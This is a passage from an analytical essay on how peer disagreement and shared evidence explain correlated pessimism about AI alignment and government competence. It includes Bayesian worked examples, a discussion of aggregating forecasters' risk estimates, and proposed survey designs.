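### Opponents who disagree about everything

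Joshi's challenge is about a pattern of opinion in a population. A related argument is about how to respond when one person who seems as clever and well informed as you are disagrees with you. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. On this view, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before working through the issue, that you would be right in a disagreement of this sort.

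Elga's argument uses a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, each become confident that a different horse won. If you were entitled to be 70% sure of your own verdict, the disagreement would give you some evidence that you are the better judge. After many such races you would be almost certain of it, although nobody had told you which horses won. He finds this absurd, so he concludes that you should be only 50% sure of your verdict.

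Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up nearly all their controversial opinions, though it seems to. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related issues. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable about it as she is, and she needn't give Beth's opinion equal weight.

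Maria, who thinks alignment is hard, may trust Tom less about governments because she thinks he is wrong about alignment. She will then take her political opinions mostly from other technical pessimists, and he will take his mostly from optimists. This could strengthen the correlation even if both are trying to find the truth. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people often trust their own side more because they infer that it is more likely to be right. Maria's inference is sound only if people who understand neural networks also tend to understand Congress, and there isn't much reason to think they do.

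One objection is that Ann takes her views on the allied issues for granted, when she should treat the whole cluster as a single disagreement with Beth. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much of her own outlook, she has no definite opinion of Beth's judgement, so the equal weight view gives her no instruction. Benjamin Sherman, in *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, an essay he submitted with a job application, argues that being unable to rate Beth's judgement doesn't entitle Ann to ignore it. She still has to explain what led Beth astray but not Ann, and if she can't, the mistake may be her own.

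Sherman borrows this question from David Christensen, who holds a view similar to Elga's. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen says such views rest partly on the idea that you must assess an opponent's credentials independently of your own reasoning about the disputed matter. *From Independence to Conciliationism* explains that this rule is meant to stop people from arguing that a claim is true, so anyone who denies it is wrong and can be ignored.

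If the two questions about AI share evidence, the rule is stricter than it first appears. Suppose Maria is pessimistic about both alignment and governments mainly because she expects a fast takeoff. She can't dismiss Tom's view of governments by pointing to his view of alignment, because both disagreements come from their disagreement about takeoff. She has to set aside the disagreement about takeoff too.

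She also has to avoid counting his two opinions as two separate mistakes. Suppose she starts with even odds that Tom is a good judge, and each unrelated mistake would halve those odds. Two unrelated mistakes would leave a 20% chance that he is a good judge. If both opinions follow from his belief about takeoff, he has made at most one mistake, and the chance should be 33%.

But Ann and Beth have less in common than Maria and Tom, since people who disagree about AI usually agree on plenty outside the dispute. They accept the same data on what AI systems can do, and many have made forecasts whose outcomes are now known, such as Christiano and Yudkowsky's on the Mathematical Olympiad. Carlsmith and Soares agree on much more than that, including that misaligned AI could kill everyone. Elga says that two people who differ on only a few linked issues may well have to count each other as equals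 or nearly so, and each should then move a good way towards the other's view.

### Which links are reasonable

None of these arguments shows that a correlation between the two pessimisms is always reasonable or always suspicious. It depends on what connects them.

| What connects the two beliefs | How it works | Does it justify the correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | People who expect fast progress think researchers and legislators will both run out of time | Yes, if they have good reason to expect fast progress and to think more time would help |
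| Inference from what laboratories do | People who think alignment is hard see the laboratories' calm as a sign of weak institutions | Yes, if competent institutions would have held back |
| Inference from what experts say | People who think experts are wrong about alignment trust them less about governments | Yes, if experts who are wrong about one tend to be wrong about the other |
| General attitude | A distrustful or anxious person gives gloomy answers to both questions | No, because a person's temperament isn't evidence about neural networks or governments |
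| Selection | The public hears mostly from people with very high or very low estimates of risk | No, although each of those people may be reasonable |
| Wording | People answer "hard" when they mean "too hard for the time institutions will allow" | It changes what they are being asked, so both answers partly report the same belief |

A "yes" in the table means that the correlation is justified, not that the pessimists are right. Someone who is 90% sure of a fast takeoff and someone who is 10% sure can both draw sensible conclusions from that about alignment and governments, but at least one of them has probably misjudged how fast AI will improve. Whether either's pessimism or optimism is justified depends on the evidence about speed.

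Even if shared evidence doesn't justify the correlation, that doesn't mean anyone has reasoned badly about AI. If a magazine interviews only the most and least worried researchers, each may have excellent reasons for their opinions about both alignment and institutions. It would still be a mistake to conclude from the interviews that the two questions are connected.

### Counting the same evidence twice

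Even a reasonable link can make people too pessimistic if they use it carelessly. In the earlier example, Maria heard most machine learning researchers say that alignment isn't hard. In response, she lowered her credence that it is hard from 0.8 to 0.68 and her credence that the researchers are reliable from 0.5 to 0.25.

The table shows where those figures come from. Each entry is her original credence in a combination, multiplied by the probability that the researchers would say "not hard" if that combination were true.

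| | Researchers are reliable | Researchers are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard** | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| **Alignment is not hard** | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

The four products add up to 0.53, so the top row gives (0.04 + 0.32) / 0.53 = 0.68 and the left column gives (0.04 + 0.09) / 0.53 = 0.25. The one statement she heard has lowered both probabilities.

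It's easy to go wrong by doing this in two steps. Maria hears the researchers, thinks they are probably mistaken, and lowers her trust in them to 0.25. She then asks how much weight to give the opinion of such an unreliable group, and starts again from 0.8. Her credence that alignment is hard now comes out at about 0.75. Her mistake is to lower her trust in the researchers because of what they said, and then use that lower trust to discount the same statement.

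If she repeats the process, her trust falls to 0.10 and her credence that alignment is hard rises to 0.78. With enough repetitions, her credence returns to 0.8, as if nobody had said anything, and she has almost no trust in the researchers.

If she has marked the researchers down twice for one statement, her beliefs about institutions are affected too. When the same researchers say that governments will cope, her credence in that should rise from 0.5 to 0.57, but it rises only to 0.52. Part of the connection between her two pessimisms is then an error, even though she was right to let the researchers' reliability affect her beliefs about governments.

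New testimony is different, because Maria may reasonably also judge researchers on any independent reason they later give for thinking that alignment is easy. But if a hundred of them repeat what they read in one survey article, she should count that as roughly one piece of evidence.

Elga would also ask where Maria's 0.8 came from. If it came from her own reading of the arguments, she is in effect assuming that she would be right about such a question four times in five. On the numbers above, the researchers' "not hard" is weaker evidence than that, because it would make someone with no view of her own only 65% confident. Maria's 0.68 is correct if she really is the better judge. If she thinks her own reading would be right only 65% of the time, she should end up at 0.5. She can't use this disagreement to show that she is better than that, just as the friends at the racecourse couldn't settle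 who was the better judge by comparing verdicts.

### What the correlation does to combined estimates

A correlation also matters when combining several people's probabilities into one. The ten reviewers' averages are 50% for Alignment Difficulty and 55% for Disempowerment. Multiplying those averages gives about 28%, but multiplying each reviewer's two figures and then averaging the products gives about 34%.

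The second method is the right one for finding what the reviewers believe on average, because it accounts for the fact that those who gave high figures for one premise mostly gave high figures for the other. An estimate of what would happen if alignment turned out to be hard should give more weight to the reviewers who expected it to be hard. Weighted this way, the average for Disempowerment is 68% instead of 55%.

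The gap grows with more premises. Multiplying the reviewers' average figures for all six gives a total risk of about 5.5%. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures and then averaging the results gives about 10%, most of which comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland. The superforecasters' figures have a similar gap. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their forecast for all six together was 1%. Some of this second gap may exist only because the median forecaster on one premise is rarely the median on the next.

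These gaps come from combining different people's forecasts, and can arise even if no reviewer made a mistake. Soares's objection, the multi-stage fallacy, is about a mistake that one person can make alone. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters about this mistake in an extra survey question. It explained that people may fail to suppose that the earlier premises are true, may not account for correlations between premises, or may avoid suitably extreme probabilities. It then asked whether multiplying their six figures gave a result significantly different from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction.

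Carlsmith's method handles correlations correctly if people use it properly, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The forecaster who was unsure how fast AI would improve had a credence of 0.5 that alignment is hard and 0.5 that institutions are weak, but 0.68 that institutions are weak if alignment is hard. Her credence in both together was therefore 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. If she mistakenly used the unconditional 0.5 for weak institutions, she would get 0.25.

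Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the ten reviewers, had a related complaint. He thought that Carlsmith's premises, which describe steps to catastrophe, led people to ask whether one particular system would take over. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody would ever deploy such a system, a much more demanding condition when many companies and countries can build one. He thought this might justify very high probabilities of failure, though people would hesitate to give them. His own probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. Carlsmith agreed that this state was necessary, but thought estimating the chance of a good outcome in general would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse AI that worked as intended.

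However, correlation makes it more likely that several bad things happen together but less likely that at least one happens, which counts against Lifland's argument about many actors. If ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do so. If they share methods and regulators, so that they all fail or all succeed, the chance is only 5%.

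Correlation can also raise the estimate in Soares's example, in which a person multiplies the probabilities of three requirements for survival and gets 22.5%. If the three tend to be met together, for instance because progress is slow, the probability of survival could be as high as 50%, the probability of the least likely requirement. Pessimists who point out that the steps to disaster are correlated should therefore consider that the steps to safety may be too.

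### Data that could tell the links apart

The simplest improvement would be to ask people how likely alignment is to be hard and how likely governments are to respond adequately, once assuming a fast takeoff and once assuming a slow one. Researchers would also ask how likely people think a fast takeoff is.

If beliefs about speed explain the correlation, it should mostly disappear within each scenario, because people who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still agree about what would follow. If a general attitude explains it, people who are more pessimistic about alignment in the fast scenario will also be more pessimistic about governments in it. The survey should also specify the time available, for example two years between the first dangerous system and the nearest rival's, so that respondents don't call alignment "hard" when they mean it is hard to finish before a competitor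 catches up.

Holding speed fixed can't show whether the correlation comes from a general attitude or from inferences about what laboratories do, since either could leave a correlation within each scenario. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether news about one question changes their minds about the other.

| Source of the correlation | After news that alignment is harder than expected | After news that governments are more competent than expected |
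|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Trust in institutions changes only if people now expect a different speed | Views on alignment change only if people now expect a different speed |
| Inference from what laboratories do | Trust in institutions falls (Maria's from 0.22 to 0.10 if she becomes certain) | Belief in hard alignment falls (Maria's from 0.69 to 0.31 if she becomes certain) |
| General attitude | Trust in institutions falls only if the news makes people gloomier in general | Belief in hard alignment falls only if the news cheers people up |
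| Selection | No change | No change |
| Wording | No change | People call alignment easier, but don't change how many years of work they think it needs |

News often bears on several questions at once. The break-in at Hugging Face was evidence about both AI systems and the company that tested them. Researchers would need news that bears on only one question, and the American elections in November 2026 come closer to that. They changed the prospects for regulation but revealed nothing about neural networks. If a pessimist decided on election night that alignment was easier than she had thought, she may have been thinking about the time available for it, drawing conclusions from the laboratories' conduct, or just in a better mood. Asking her before and after the election how many years of work alignment needs would help to show which.

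Researchers could also test whether people use evidence twice. Before an announcement, such as the results of a new expert survey, they would ask each participant how likely each result would be if alignment were hard and if it weren't. Those estimates determine how far the participant's credence should move. Someone in Maria's position should end up at 0.68, so a group in her position that averaged 0.75 would be discounting the news too much. If individuals' final credences varied by about 0.15 around the correct figure, roughly 36 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.07.
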